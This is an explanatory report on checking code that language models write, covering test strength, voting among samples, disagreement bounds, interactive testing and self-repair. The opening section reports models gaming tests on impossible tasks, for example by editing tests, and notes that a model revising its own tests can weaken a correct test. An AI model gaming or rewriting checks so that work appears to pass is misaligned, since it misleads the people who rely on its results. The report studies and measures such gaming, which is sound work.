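Clearer instructions are the cheapest remedy, and their effect varies widely. Zhong and colleagues compared a loose instruction with one that told the model to stop and explain if a test was wrong. In a separate experiment, they let the model end the task by asking for human help. The table shows the share of impossible tasks that models passed in these experiments and in Anthropic's tests of an instruction against gaming:

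| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instruction | GPT-5, contest problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instruction | GPT-5, SWE-bench tasks | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instruction | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench tasks | 55% | 50% |
| Option to ask for human help | GPT-5, SWE-bench tasks | 54% | 9% |
| Option to ask for human help | o3, SWE-bench tasks | 49% | 12% |
| Instruction against gaming | Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's tasks | 45.0% | 37.5% |
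| Instruction against gaming | Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's tasks | 37.5% | 20.0% |

The option to ask for help had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the two OpenAI models. An instruction that works for one model or kind of task may therefore do little for another.

Zhong and colleagues also restricted access to the tests. When the tests were read-only, models could no longer pass by editing them but still gamed them in other ways. Hiding the tests reduced the rate of gaming to almost zero, but models then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. The near-zero rate is partly due to the experiment's design, because a model that cannot see a wrong expected value has little chance of matching it.

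Stronger tests reduce q directly. In the example with p = q = 0.05, catching nine in ten of the wrong programs that now pass would raise the share of accepted programs that are correct from 50% to 91%, which no number of extra samples could do. Chambon and colleagues strengthened the tests for a collection of contest problems before training on it. For each problem, a language model wrote ten programs that generate inputs, and the team kept only the tests on which human solutions agreed. They added 430,215 correctness tests and discarded most of the problems, many because the tests or solutions were unreliable. They report that the generated programs became faster but that scores for correctness alone stayed about level, so these results don't measure how far the new tests lowered q.

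Held-out tests can reveal gaming, though they do not prevent it. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote patches and a separate tool generated tests for them. Of the 229 patches that passed the generated tests, 50 failed the held-out ones. After the model revised its patches using the generated tests' results, 22 more passed the generated tests, but the number of passing patches that failed the held-out tests rose by 14. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 13. In both cases, wrong patches made up more than half of the net gain.

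### A record of what a pass rests on

A bare "passed" gives no sign of whether the tests helped to choose the program. In November 2026, Wu and colleagues proposed recording the evidence for each verdict in five parts, which they drew up while auditing 33 studies of tests and patches. ChatGPT's faulty answer to problem 58 would have a record like this:

| Part | What to record | ChatGPT's answer to problem 58 |
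|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Who wrote the tests, and whether the tests or their results influenced the program | OpenAI's researchers wrote them; they have been public since 2021, so the model may have trained on them |
| Behavioural scope | Which inputs and behaviours the tests cover | A few pairs of lists, none of which exposes the fault |
| Oracle basis and dependence | Where the expected results come from, and whether that source is independent of the program's author | Correct outputs written into the tests |
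| Execution integrity | What ran, in which environment, and how the system handled errors and time limits | The version of Python matters, because the language does not guarantee the order of a set |
| Label adjudication | Who decided whether the program was right, and on what grounds | EvalPlus found an input for which the output is out of order, and the description asks for sorted output |

Wu and colleagues count a test as visible if its verdict helped to choose the program, even if nobody showed the model the test's text. By this rule, the hidden tests that supply the reward in reinforcement learning are not held out. The same applies to a benchmark's tests if a developer runs them repeatedly and keeps the best version of an agent.

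Wu and colleagues also ask for the number of candidates and the rule for choosing among them, which would distinguish a program that passed on the first attempt from one that passed on the fiftieth. They do not combine the record's five parts into a score, because strong evidence in one part does not make up for a weakness in another. Disputed cases stay in the record, marked as uncertain. They have not yet measured whether different people would fill in the record the same way, or whether it would save reviewers work.

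## How can code be checked when nobody has written trusted tests?

The checks described so far use tests or reference solutions that people prepared in advance. Someone who asks a chatbot for a new function usually has neither. But the model can write tests as well as code, and it can write the code many times so that a computer can compare the versions. Sometimes an older program does the same job and can supply the expected outputs. These substitutes take little human effort and find many faults, but with any of them, the check and the code may be wrong in the same way.

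### Letting programs and tests vote

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described an early method that had a single model write both the programs and the tests, then looked for agreement between them. To get each test, the researchers gave the model a function's first line and description, a placeholder for the body, and the word `assert`, which begins a check in Python. The model completed the line with an input and a predicted output. The researchers removed the examples from the problem descriptions so that the model could not copy them.

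CodeT then runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. CodeT returns any program from the group with the highest score. In the paper's example, the task is to square a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, so their group scores 6, while a lone program that passes four tests scores 4. CodeT therefore returns one of the two programs, even though each passes fewer tests than the lone program.

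CodeT raised the success rate on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8% by choosing among 100 programs per problem from the strongest version of Codex. A perfect choice would have reached 92.1%, so the method closed about two-fifths of the gap. It helped much less on the hard contest problems in CodeContests, where it raised the rate from 0.7% to 2.1%, while a perfect choice among 1,000 programs would have reached 13.9%.

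Chen, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that two wrong programs seldom behave alike by chance. The second assumption is reasonable for slips, since there are many ways to make one, but not for misreadings of the request.

Suppose someone wants the elements two lists share, without duplicates, and 60 of the model's 100 programs keep the duplicates. The model also writes 100 tests. Fifty involve no duplicates, so every program passes them. Another 30 require the duplicates to stay, and 20 require them to be removed. The 60 wrong programs each pass 80 tests, for a score of 60 × 80 = 4,800, while the 40 correct programs each pass 70, for a score of 40 × 70 = 2,800. A program picked at random would be right 40% of the time, but CodeT picks a wrong one every time because its voting favors the more common reading of the task.

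The same kind of agreement can filter tests instead of programs. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) describes a system that discards generated tests when they don't fit the consensus between tests and sampled programs. *TDD-Agent* (2026) lets the model revise both its tests and its code after a failure. This makes sense when the test is wrong, but the model can also make the code and tests agree by weakening a correct test.

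### What the theory adds

CodeT's scoring rule began as a heuristic. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) interpret it as an estimate of the probability that a program is correct. The estimate multiplies the share of sampled programs that behave identically to the program by the share of generated tests it passes.

Requiring identical behaviour makes the estimate noisy, because a single odd test can split a group of nearly identical programs. Menet and colleagues propose giving partial credit equal to the share of tests on which two programs get the same result. Suppose the true share is 90% and we compare the programs on ten random tests. The observed share will usually be between 80% and 100%. The strict rule gives 1 if all ten results match, which happens 35% of the time, and 0 otherwise. The signal-to-noise ratio, defined here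 as the squared mean divided by the variance, is 90 for partial credit and about 0.5 for the strict rule. Menet and colleagues prove that with m independently sampled tests, partial credit improves this ratio by a factor of at least m².

Two programs can agree on 90% of tests when only one is right, so a steadier estimate may not be a better guide to correctness. In the team's experiments, the strict scores ranked programs by correctness slightly better than the averaged ones. Averaging still tended to select correct programs more often, but how much any selection method helped depended heavily on the tasks. With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and ten samples per task, a random choice was right for 42.0% of a set of quantum-computing problems. CodeT's rule raised this to 51.3%, and averaging raised it to 54.1%. On the hardest tasks in BigCodeBench, which require many software libraries,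 the three figures were 37.2%, 37.3% and 38.2%.

Their other main result concerns a model that writes code and tests, sees the results and tries again. Over T attempts, its average shortfall from the best possible solution is at most

β√(Γ/T) + Δ

Γ measures how much the model has to learn about how code behaves when it runs, and β depends on the number of combinations of code and tests. The first term shrinks with more attempts. The second, Δ, is the loss that remains because the description does not fully specify what the requester wants, and running more code does not reduce it.

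The proof assumes that the model behaves like a Thompson sampler, which tries each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. Menet and colleagues argue that training on records of failed and successful attempts pushes models towards this behaviour, but their evidence is indirect. The proof also splits a solution's true score into a part that tests reveal and a hidden part, and assumes that the two are independent. This independence is hard to satisfy exactly, because Menet and colleagues define the hidden part as the true score minus the part that tests reveal.

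The practical prediction is still plausible. To estimate Δ, the team had an open-weight Qwen3 model revise its code for ten rounds, using either the benchmark's own tests or tests the model wrote itself. The final success rates differed by 31 percentage points on the BigCodeBench tasks and 16 on the quantum-computing tasks. They were almost the same on problems from the practice site LeetCode, whose descriptions usually include examples.

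Ambiguous descriptions probably don't fully explain these gaps. GPT-OSS-120B and another model, MiniMax-M2.1, made good use of the benchmarks' tests but gained almost nothing from tests they wrote themselves. Every model got the same descriptions, so part of the problem must be that some models write poor tests.

### A bug that passed all sixteen tests

Nunez and Najafirad (2026) give a small example in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*. The task was to maintain two lists, A and B, while carrying out a series of operations. The operations could change an element, find the smallest value in a range, or copy one list over the other. One generated program copied B to A with the first of these lines, when it needed the second:

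```python
A = B
A = B[:]
```

In Python, the first line makes A another name for B's list instead of copying it, a fault known as aliasing. If B is [4, 7] and the program then changes B's first element to 1, the smallest value in A should still be 4, but the program returns 1.

The program passed all 16 of the selected model-generated tests but failed 4 of the benchmark's 8 tests. A test can expose the fault only if it copies a list, changes either the original or the copy, and then queries the other. The generated tests used short series of operations and never combined these three steps.

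The 16 tests that missed the aliasing fault all had different inputs and rejected different sets of sampled programs. Nunez and Najafirad start with 32 generated tests and remove those that are malformed, repeat an input, or reject the same sampled programs as another test. In a task about a number sequence, for example, tests for the third and fourth terms rejected the same two of 16 programs, so the second test was redundant.

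Generated tests are still informative. Nunez and Najafirad trained a model specifically to write tests that separate correct programs from incorrect ones. On problems outside the training set, 86.8% of programs that passed all 16 of its tests were correct by the benchmark's tests, compared with 53.7% of those that passed 12 to 15 and 4.2% of those that passed three or fewer. Even so, about one in eight programs that passed all 16 was wrong.

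### Whole test suites from a specification

That model was small, but the strongest agents also leave large gaps when testing a whole application. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured this with *TestSuiteBench*, a benchmark of 165 open-source command-line applications. For each application, an agent receives a detailed specification, typically more than 5,000 words long, and writes a complete test suite without seeing the program.

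The researchers judged the suite by mutation testing. They made an average of 74 mutants per application, each a copy of the program that violates one requirement. They discarded any generated test that failed on the original program, because a test that rejects everything would otherwise appear to catch every mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the remaining tests detect. In a separate experiment, the same agents wrote the application from the specification, and the researchers ran the reference tests on it.

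| Agent's model | Generated tests that pass on the original (%) | Mutation score (%) | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1 | 55.5 | 91.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3 | 50.1 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2 | 37.9 | 86.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4 | 37.7 | 86.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1 | 28.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1 | 19.3 | 65.4 |

On average, 88% of the generated tests were valid, but even the best suites missed more than 40% of the mutants. Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. The scores measure different things, so passing 92% of tests is not necessarily a better result than detecting 55% of mutants. But the results show that a long suite of passing tests can seem more thorough than it is.

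Misunderstanding the specification explains little of GPT-5.6 Sol's low mutation score. When Sol could also run the original program, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol's suites contained about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites. Opus 5 wrote almost as many tests as the reference suites had, and its mutation score was much higher.

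Tests also missed bugs for reasons other than size. One mutant of a code-search tool searched only the first file named in a command, and Sol missed it because each of its tests named only one file. Another mutant produced a script for the wrong command-line shell. Opus 5 tested this feature but checked only that the script was long and mentioned the tool's commands, which was also true of the wrong script.

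The mutants are deliberately narrow, and 73% of them fail exactly one reference test, so they may be harder to detect than ordinary mistakes. But the specifications make the agents' task easier, because the researchers wrote them from the reference tests and refined them until little was ambiguous. When they replaced the specifications for 30 applications with the developers' own documentation, Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

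### Separating right patches from wrong ones

Instead of mutants, which are artificial faults, *SWEPatchTest* uses patches written by coding agents. Across 619 tasks from three benchmarks, 27,749 of these patches pass the official tests and 54,830 fail them. An agent writes tests for an issue, and the researchers run them on all the patches for that task.

A common way to judge a generated test is to check that it fails on the original code and passes with the gold patch. The strictest measure in *SWEPatchTest* also requires the test suite to accept every correct patch and reject every wrong one. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on this measure, meeting it on 9.2% of tasks, although its tests passed the simpler check on 59.3%. The error range for the 9.2% figure is 7.0% to 11.5%, so its lead over Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 7.9%, may be due to chance.

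The 9.2% understates how useful the tests are, because an average task has about 134 patches and a single mistaken verdict counts as failure. The researchers had also removed the tasks that most agents found easy. Sol, the agent mentioned earlier, wrote tests that rejected 89% of wrong patches but accepted only half of the correct ones. If 70% of the patches a team received were correct, at least 91% of those that passed Sol's tests would be correct.

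That calculation assumes that a model's tests catch its own mistakes as well as they catch other models' mistakes. The patches came from many different agents, so *SWEPatchTest* does not show how often a model's tests repeat its own misreadings.

The official verdicts are also open to dispute. One issue concerned Caddy, a web server that failed to start if its default setting listed several addresses. Sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error when the setting was empty, so it rejected a patch that they accept. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty setting. Requiring the error made Sol's test overspecified, but the official tests might be at fault in the disagreement over order.

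Better tests can also help produce better code. The same researchers trained a small model on examples of test writing, which they chose by how well the tests separated correct patches from incorrect ones. The model's success rate at fixing issues in SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.5% to 71.8%. The training added data as well as selecting it, so the gain is not entirely due to the selection.

### Using an existing program as the oracle

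If an older program already does what the new one should do, its output for any input is the expected output. A team can then use differential testing, running both programs on as many inputs as it can generate and comparing the results. This suits ports to another language and re-creations of well-known software. Egashira and colleagues note that agents have recently rebuilt a C compiler and a web browser with little human help, and that such projects can draw on existing tests and implementations, which new software lacks.

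Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a benchmark in *ProgramBench*. Each of its 200 tasks gives an agent a compiled program and its documentation, but not its source code. The agent has to write a program that behaves the same way, and can use any language. The originals range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter.

Another agent wrote the tests, with access to the original's source code. It ran the original on varied inputs and turned what it observed into assertions, then wrote more tests for lines of code that no test had reached. A separate tool flagged weak assertions, such as those that checked only that the program finished without an error. A dummy program that did nothing useful passed 18.5% of the tests on average without this tool and 3.7% with it. The researchers then deleted the tests that the dummy still passed.

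The result was 248,853 tests. In a sample of 100 projects, the generated tests covered an average of 79.7% of lines, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. On 12 projects whose developers had written dedicated tests of the whole program, the generated tests covered slightly less than the developers' tests (62.2% against 66.1%). Coverage is weak evidence that tests catch faults, and it was sometimes low for large programs, at 47% of lines for FFmpeg and 13% for Doxygen, a documentation tool.

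None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tried in spring 2026 fully reproduced any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. *TestSuiteBench* uses most of the same programs and tests but gives agents detailed written specifications instead of a running program, so its results are not directly comparable. By October, the two strongest agents on it passed about 92% of the tests on average.

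Yang and colleagues say that a program which fails one of their tests is definitely incorrect, but that is true only if the original program's behaviour is the specification. Tests drawn from an old program's behaviour require the new program to repeat its bugs. Egashira and colleagues had to remove tests that expected a crash at a particular line of the original's source code. Copying a bug may be right for a port, since other software may depend on it, but someone who only wants a new program that does the same job would probably prefer it without the bugs.

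Comparing outputs also doesn't reveal whether a rewritten program is far slower or uses far more memory than the original, and ProgramBench does not measure either. Nor can the comparison establish that the agent rewrote anything, because a program that passes every request to the original will match it perfectly. ProgramBench counts this as cheating and makes the original impossible to read or copy.

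A team that ports a program usually has the old program's tests, but these were written with the old code in mind and may miss mistakes introduced by translation. For example, whole-number division of −7 by 2 gives −4 in Python but −3 in C. A line-by-line port could therefore be wrong for negative numbers and still pass every old test that uses only positive ones. Running both versions on random inputs or recorded requests from real users would probably find this error quickly. This method is less suited to faults that depend on timing, because even the old program may behave differently from one run to the next.

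### Disagreement between samples

When there is no older program to compare with, a user can ask the model for several programs and compare their outputs. If the specification allows only one output for each input, two programs that give different outputs for the same input cannot both be right. The frequency of such differences therefore gives a lower limit on how often the model is wrong.

Let E be the error rate, the probability that a randomly sampled program gives the wrong output on a random input. Let D be the disagreement rate, the probability that two such programs give different outputs on the same input. Whenever they differ, the first is wrong or the second is wrong, or both are. The probability of this is at most the sum of their separate error rates, so

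D ≤ E + E, and therefore E ≥ D/2

If two samples disagree on 30% of inputs, we can conclude that the model's error rate is at least 15% without knowing which sample is right.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) proved this bound in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* and tested the method on 16 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 4 Opus. For each task in HumanEval and MBPP, they sampled ten programs per model and ran them on 1,000 inputs made by altering the benchmark's own. They used the reference solutions to measure how often the programs were actually wrong.

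Disagreement between programs written for the same task revealed 69% of the MBPP tasks on which a model made errors, and 66% of those in HumanEval. With only two programs per task, it still revealed 40% of GPT-4o's failed tasks in MBPP and 33% in HumanEval. Going from ten programs to fifty raised GPT-4o's detection rate on MBPP from 72% to 81%, but took five times as much computation. A higher temperature also helped, because it makes the programs more varied.

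The measure ranked the models in nearly the same order as their pass@1 test scores, with a rank correlation of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Valentin and colleagues conclude that disagreement can reliably replace reference solutions when comparing models. Their evidence supports this for models that differ as widely in ability as these did, but closely matched models would be harder to rank. Disagreement is a much weaker guide to whether a particular program is correct. Across tasks, the correlation between a model's disagreement and its error rate was only 0.56 on MBPP and 0.69 on HumanEval.

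Valentin and colleagues also say that the method never raises a false alarm, but this depends on their assumption that each input has a single correct output. If a request doesn't specify ascending or descending order, two programs can disagree on almost every input and both be acceptable. The disagreement then reveals an ambiguity in the request. Menet and colleagues suggest using such disagreement to decide when to ask the user for clarification. In their experiments, disagreement among a model's last few attempts gave estimates of Δ of 27% for the BigCodeBench tasks and 12% for the quantum-computing ones, compared with 31% and 16% when they used the benchmarks' tests.

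### When every sample makes the same mistake

The bound proves that a model with a high disagreement rate is often wrong, but it doesn't prove that a model with a low rate is usually right. Suppose every wrong program gives the same wrong output. Two samples then disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2E(1 − E), where E is the error rate. This probability is 18% whether E is 10% or 90%, and it is zero if every sample is wrong.

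Engineers encountered this problem long before language models. Designers of safety-critical systems had hoped to have separate teams write versions of the same program and then use the majority output, expecting the teams to make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification, and the researchers ran them on a million random inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

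Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01% of inputs. But suppose all the failures fall within a difficult 2% of inputs, and each program has a 50% chance of failing on each of these. Each program still fails on 1% of inputs overall, but both fail on 0.5%, which is 50 times as often.

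Samples from one model have much more in common than those students did, because they come from the same weights and the same prompt. Valentin and colleagues' results give some idea of the effect. On MBPP tasks where a model's ten programs never differed in their outputs, the programs still gave wrong outputs 19% of the time on average, compared with 30% over all tasks. On HumanEval, the figures were 5% and 11%.

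Some of the 19% may come from flaws in the benchmark. One MBPP problem asks for a function that returns true if a string "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The reference solution accepts "aa_bb" but rejects "aa_bb_cc", because it allows exactly two sequences. If a model's programs all accept "aa_bb_cc", they follow a reasonable reading of the description, but the study would still count the answer as an error. Either way, the user gets ten programs that agree with each other but don't do what the person who set the task intended.

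Egashira and colleagues found that combining test suites from different models helped only slightly. Claude Opus 5's suite alone detected 54% of the mutants, and adding those of Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol raised this to 59%. If each suite had missed mutants independently of the others, only about 18% would have escaped all three, but 41% did. The models may share a misunderstanding, but some mutants fail only on unusual combinations of inputs, which any tester might overlook.

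### Rules that every output must obey

Property-based tests reduce the dependence on a model's guesses because they don't require predicting particular outputs. A tool generates many random inputs and looks for one whose output breaks a rule that every output must obey. The check on problem 58 described earlier is a property-based test, so nobody has to work out the answer for any particular pair of lists.

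A rule can also cover a series of operations. For lists A and B, a rule might be that changing one list after a copy must not change the other. A tool that generates long random series of operations would soon copy a list, change one of the two and query the other. None of the 16 generated tests did this.

Someone still has to choose the rules, and incomplete rules let wrong programs through. If the only rule is that the output must be sorted, a function that always returns an empty list will pass. If a model misreads the request, the rules it writes will contain the same mistake. A person has a better chance of noticing the mistake in a rule than in a list of expected values, because one sentence about all outputs is easier to review than a hundred separate values. But many requests, such as the earlier one to make a web page less cluttered, may have no rule precise enough for a computer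 to check.

### Asking the user

The user usually knows what the code should do, so a tool can ask. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) built such a tool, TiCoder, described in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*. The model first writes a set of programs and a set of tests. TiCoder shows the user one test at a time, such as a claim that the function returns true for "aa_bb_cc", and the user marks it right, wrong or undefined. TiCoder then discards the programs that conflict with the answer and picks another test. At the end, the user receives the approved tests and a ranked list of the remaining programs.

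TiCoder chooses which tests to ask the user about by how evenly they divide the programs. A test's score is the number of programs that pass it or the number that fail it, whichever is smaller, divided by the larger. A test that splits ten programs five to five scores 1, and one that splits them nine to one scores 0.11. An even split removes half of the programs whatever the user answers, so five such questions can single out one behaviour among 32.

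*Intent Formalization* (2026) illustrates the process with a request to find the elements that two lists share, which is almost identical to problem 58. The user rejects one of the proposed tests, making clear that the result should contain no duplicates, and TiCoder discards the programs that keep them. This would have prevented the mistaken vote in the earlier example, because the user's answer rules out a program no matter how many samples agree with it.

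Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, who judged generated code correctly about twice as often with the tool as without it, according to the summary in *Intent Formalization*, and reported less mental effort. The researchers also simulated users on MBPP and HumanEval by using the reference solutions to answer TiCoder's questions. Within five questions, pass@1 rose by an average of about 46 percentage points across four models. The simulated answers were always correct, so real users, who make mistakes and don't always know what they want, would gain less.

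Code chosen by CodeT was correct considerably more often than single samples, so Fakhoury and colleagues go too far when they argue that users have no more reason to trust it than code straight from the model. But they are right that agreement among samples adds no information about what the user meant, whereas an example the user has confirmed does.

TiCoder is weakest when all the sampled programs misread the request in the same way. A test that every program passes scores 0 and goes to the bottom of the list, so users are least likely to see the tests that would expose the shared mistake. They might still catch it by rejecting a low-ranked test, if the tool gets that far. Users also have to be able to judge the tests. Most people can say whether "aa_bb_cc" should count, but Fakhoury and colleagues expect the method to break down for tests that need elaborate set-ups, which users may not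 be able to assess.

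## Can a model repair its code from error messages and failed tests?

When a program fails a check, the user can discard it and ask for another, or show the model what went wrong and ask for a correction. Coding agents do the latter many times in a row. The procedure is a loop:

1. The model writes a program from the specification.
2. A computer runs the program on the available tests.
3. If a test fails, the system collects feedback, such as an error message.
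4. The model receives the specification, the failed program and the feedback, and writes a new version.
5. The new version goes back to step 2. The loop stops when a version passes every test or the allowed number of rounds runs out.

Since the tests helped to produce the final program, only held-out tests can give independent evidence that it is correct.

### What the feedback contains

Feedback can be a bare statement that the program is wrong or a full diagnosis. ChatGPT's answer to problem 58, which sorts the shared elements of two lists and then scrambles them, could receive any of these:

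| Feedback | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare failure | The function is wrong. |
| Error message | `TypeError` in the line that sorts, if the lists mix numbers with words |
| Failing test | When both lists are [6, 8, 1], the function returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8]. |
| Execution trace | The list is [1, 6, 8] after the second line and [8, 1, 6] after the third. |
| Model's own explanation | The last line converts the sorted list to a set, which can lose the order. |
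| Person's comment | Return the list as soon as you have sorted it. |

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of feedback. In one task, GPT-4 translated 560 functions from C++ to Python, with ten tests for each, and got 77.3% right at the first attempt. Repair raised this to 80.9% when the model was told only that its translation was wrong, to 88.8% when it also saw the test results, and to 90.4% when it explained its code line by line as well. The study used the same tests for feedback and scoring, so some of the gain may be overfitting.

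The test results may have helped so much because the two languages differ in ways that appear only when the code runs. Such differences accounted for over 30% of GPT-3.5's successful corrections. On MBPP, where the model saw one of three tests, the bare notice produced 6.0 of the 7.8 points that GPT-4 gained from test results. A failing test can also supply a missing part of the specification. More than a tenth of the faulty MBPP programs needed only a different order or type of arguments.

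More detailed feedback does not always help a model repair its code. *From Code to Correctness* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MGDebugger, in which a model splits a program into small functions and derives tests for each from the tests of the whole program. The model then repairs the functions from the bottom up, starting with those that call no others. To locate a fault, it predicts step by step how the variables change instead of reading a recorded trace.

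With a small DeepSeek model, MGDebugger raised the HumanEval score from 76.8% to 94.5%, while telling the model only that its code had failed raised it to 82.3%. Every method had ten rounds, but one round of MGDebugger covers all the small functions and so takes many more calls to the model. Using recorded traces instead of predicted ones lowered the score to 92.7%. Shi and colleagues suggest that irrelevant detail in a full trace distracts the model. But that drop is only three of 164 programs, and the repair rate they report for the same variant implies a drop of eleven, so either the score or the repair rate must be wrong.

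A person's explanation of a bug can help a model repair its code much more than the model's own explanation does. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, showed 40 of GPT-4's failed programs to 16 people, nearly all graduate students, who explained what was wrong. GPT-4 then attempted repairs using either their explanations or its own. The repairs passed 52.6% of the time with the human explanations and 33.3% with GPT-4's. On the three hardest tasks, the rates were 14.7% and 3.7%. The participants had seen the error message and two of GPT-4's explanations before writing theirs, so the experiment measures what a person can add to the model's diagnosis.

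GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the participants. One program was supposed to declare a candidate the winner of an election if they had more votes than any other. It instead required more than half of all votes, so it called for a runoff when the leader had four of eleven. GPT-4 suggested changing "more than half" to "at least half", which would still have led to a runoff in that example. GPT-4's explanations never included doubts, while the participants' sometimes did.

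### Repair or a new program?

Each repair attempt uses a model call that could have produced a new program instead. Let p be the probability that a new program passes, and r the probability that one repair attempt fixes a failed program. If all attempts are independent, repair is the better use of the next call only if r is greater than p.

Suppose that p = 0.3 and the user can afford ten calls. The chance that at least one of ten new programs passes is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97.2%. The alternative is to draw five programs and try once to repair each one that fails. The chance of success is then

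1 − (0.7 × (1 − r))⁵

If a new program passes the tests with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one of ten independently written programs passes is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97.2%. The model could instead write five programs and try to repair each failure once. If each repair succeeds with probability r, the chance of getting a passing program is also 97.2% when r = 0.3, but 94.5% when r = 0.2 and 99.5% when r = 0.5. If the model diagnoses the fault in a separate call, a repair takes as many calls as writing two new programs, so repair is more likely to succeed than writing new programs only if r exceeds 1 − 0.7², or 0.51.

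Independence fails in practice, partly because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the average p of 0.3 comes from two equally common kinds of task, easy ones where p is 0.6 and impossible ones where it is 0. A failure makes it more likely that the task is impossible, so the chance that a new program passes drops to 17%. A repair with r = 0.2 would then be the better choice, even though 0.2 is below the average p. A fair comparison therefore tests repairs and new programs on the same failed tasks.

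Repairs of the same program are not independent either. If the program is based on a misreading of the task, every repair may preserve that misreading.

Olausson and colleagues compared repairing failed programs with generating new ones on contest and interview problems from APPS, keeping the total number of generated programs equal. Generating ten programs with GPT-4 and repairing each failure once succeeded 1.05 times as often as generating 20 new programs. Generating two programs and attempting ten repairs of each succeeded 0.97 times as often as generating 22. Starting with more programs made it more likely that at least one was close enough to correct for a repair to work. GPT-3.5 gained little or nothing from repair on these problems.

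When GPT-3.5 used GPT-4's diagnoses of its failures instead of its own, the share of its repairs that passed rose from 4.7% to 11.5%, and repair then worked better than sampling new programs. Olausson and colleagues concluded that the models' inability to explain what was wrong with their code limited how well they could repair it.

### A placebo for self-repair

Comparing repair with a single attempt cannot separate the value of feedback from the value of trying again. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated them with a design borrowed from medical trials, using three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of small models from 2024. Each model had up to eight retries on 378 MBPP tasks with extended tests. The placebo was the failed program with a notice that it was wrong. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with model size in billions of parameters (the numbers set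 by training):

| What the model received on each retry | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| The task alone | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| The failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| The failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

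Test output seems to help the smallest model by 12.2 points compared with no retries, but the model scores 6.1 points lower with test output than when it is simply asked again. The differences between test output and the placebo were too small to distinguish from chance at any model size, though a benefit of a point or two could easily go undetected with 378 tasks.

Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, a tendency to stay close to the earlier attempt. Models that saw their failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they saw only the task. Adding solved examples from other tasks did not have the same effect, so prompt length alone does not explain it.

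Repair trailed resampling by more in models that did worse on their first attempt, including two from another family, DeepSeek-Coder. At 7 billion parameters, the two methods were statistically tied. Verma's explanation is that a stronger model's failed program is a better starting point. If so, repair might overtake resampling in the much larger models now in use, but this experiment did not test any.

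### How quickly the gains fade

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, fitted a curve to the results of successive repair attempts on HumanEval:

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt t, E₀ is the effectiveness of the first program, and λ is the rate of decay. For Llama 3.1 8B, λ was about 1.11, so each attempt was about a third as effective as the one before. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.46, so each attempt was 63% as effective as the one before. Most of the 18 models lost 60% to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts.

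A falling repair rate doesn't prove that the model is stuck, because the easiest programs are repaired first, leaving the harder ones. A better test is to clear the conversation partway through and start again from the task. With the total fixed at six attempts, this raised Llama's final score from 72.6% to 82.3% and that of a DeepSeek model from 84.1% to 92.1%. All nine models improved with at least one of the two restart times, though two did slightly worse with the earlier one.

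More capable models also make most of their gains early. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models from 2024 and 2025 up to four rounds of repair. All of them improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 67.7% to 86.4% on MBPP after one round, but only to 90.7% after three more. Across the models, the first two rounds accounted for at least 76% of the total gain.

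Success depended on the kind of error. The models repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. The error message for an undefined name identifies the fault, while a wrong answer may come from a fault anywhere in the program.

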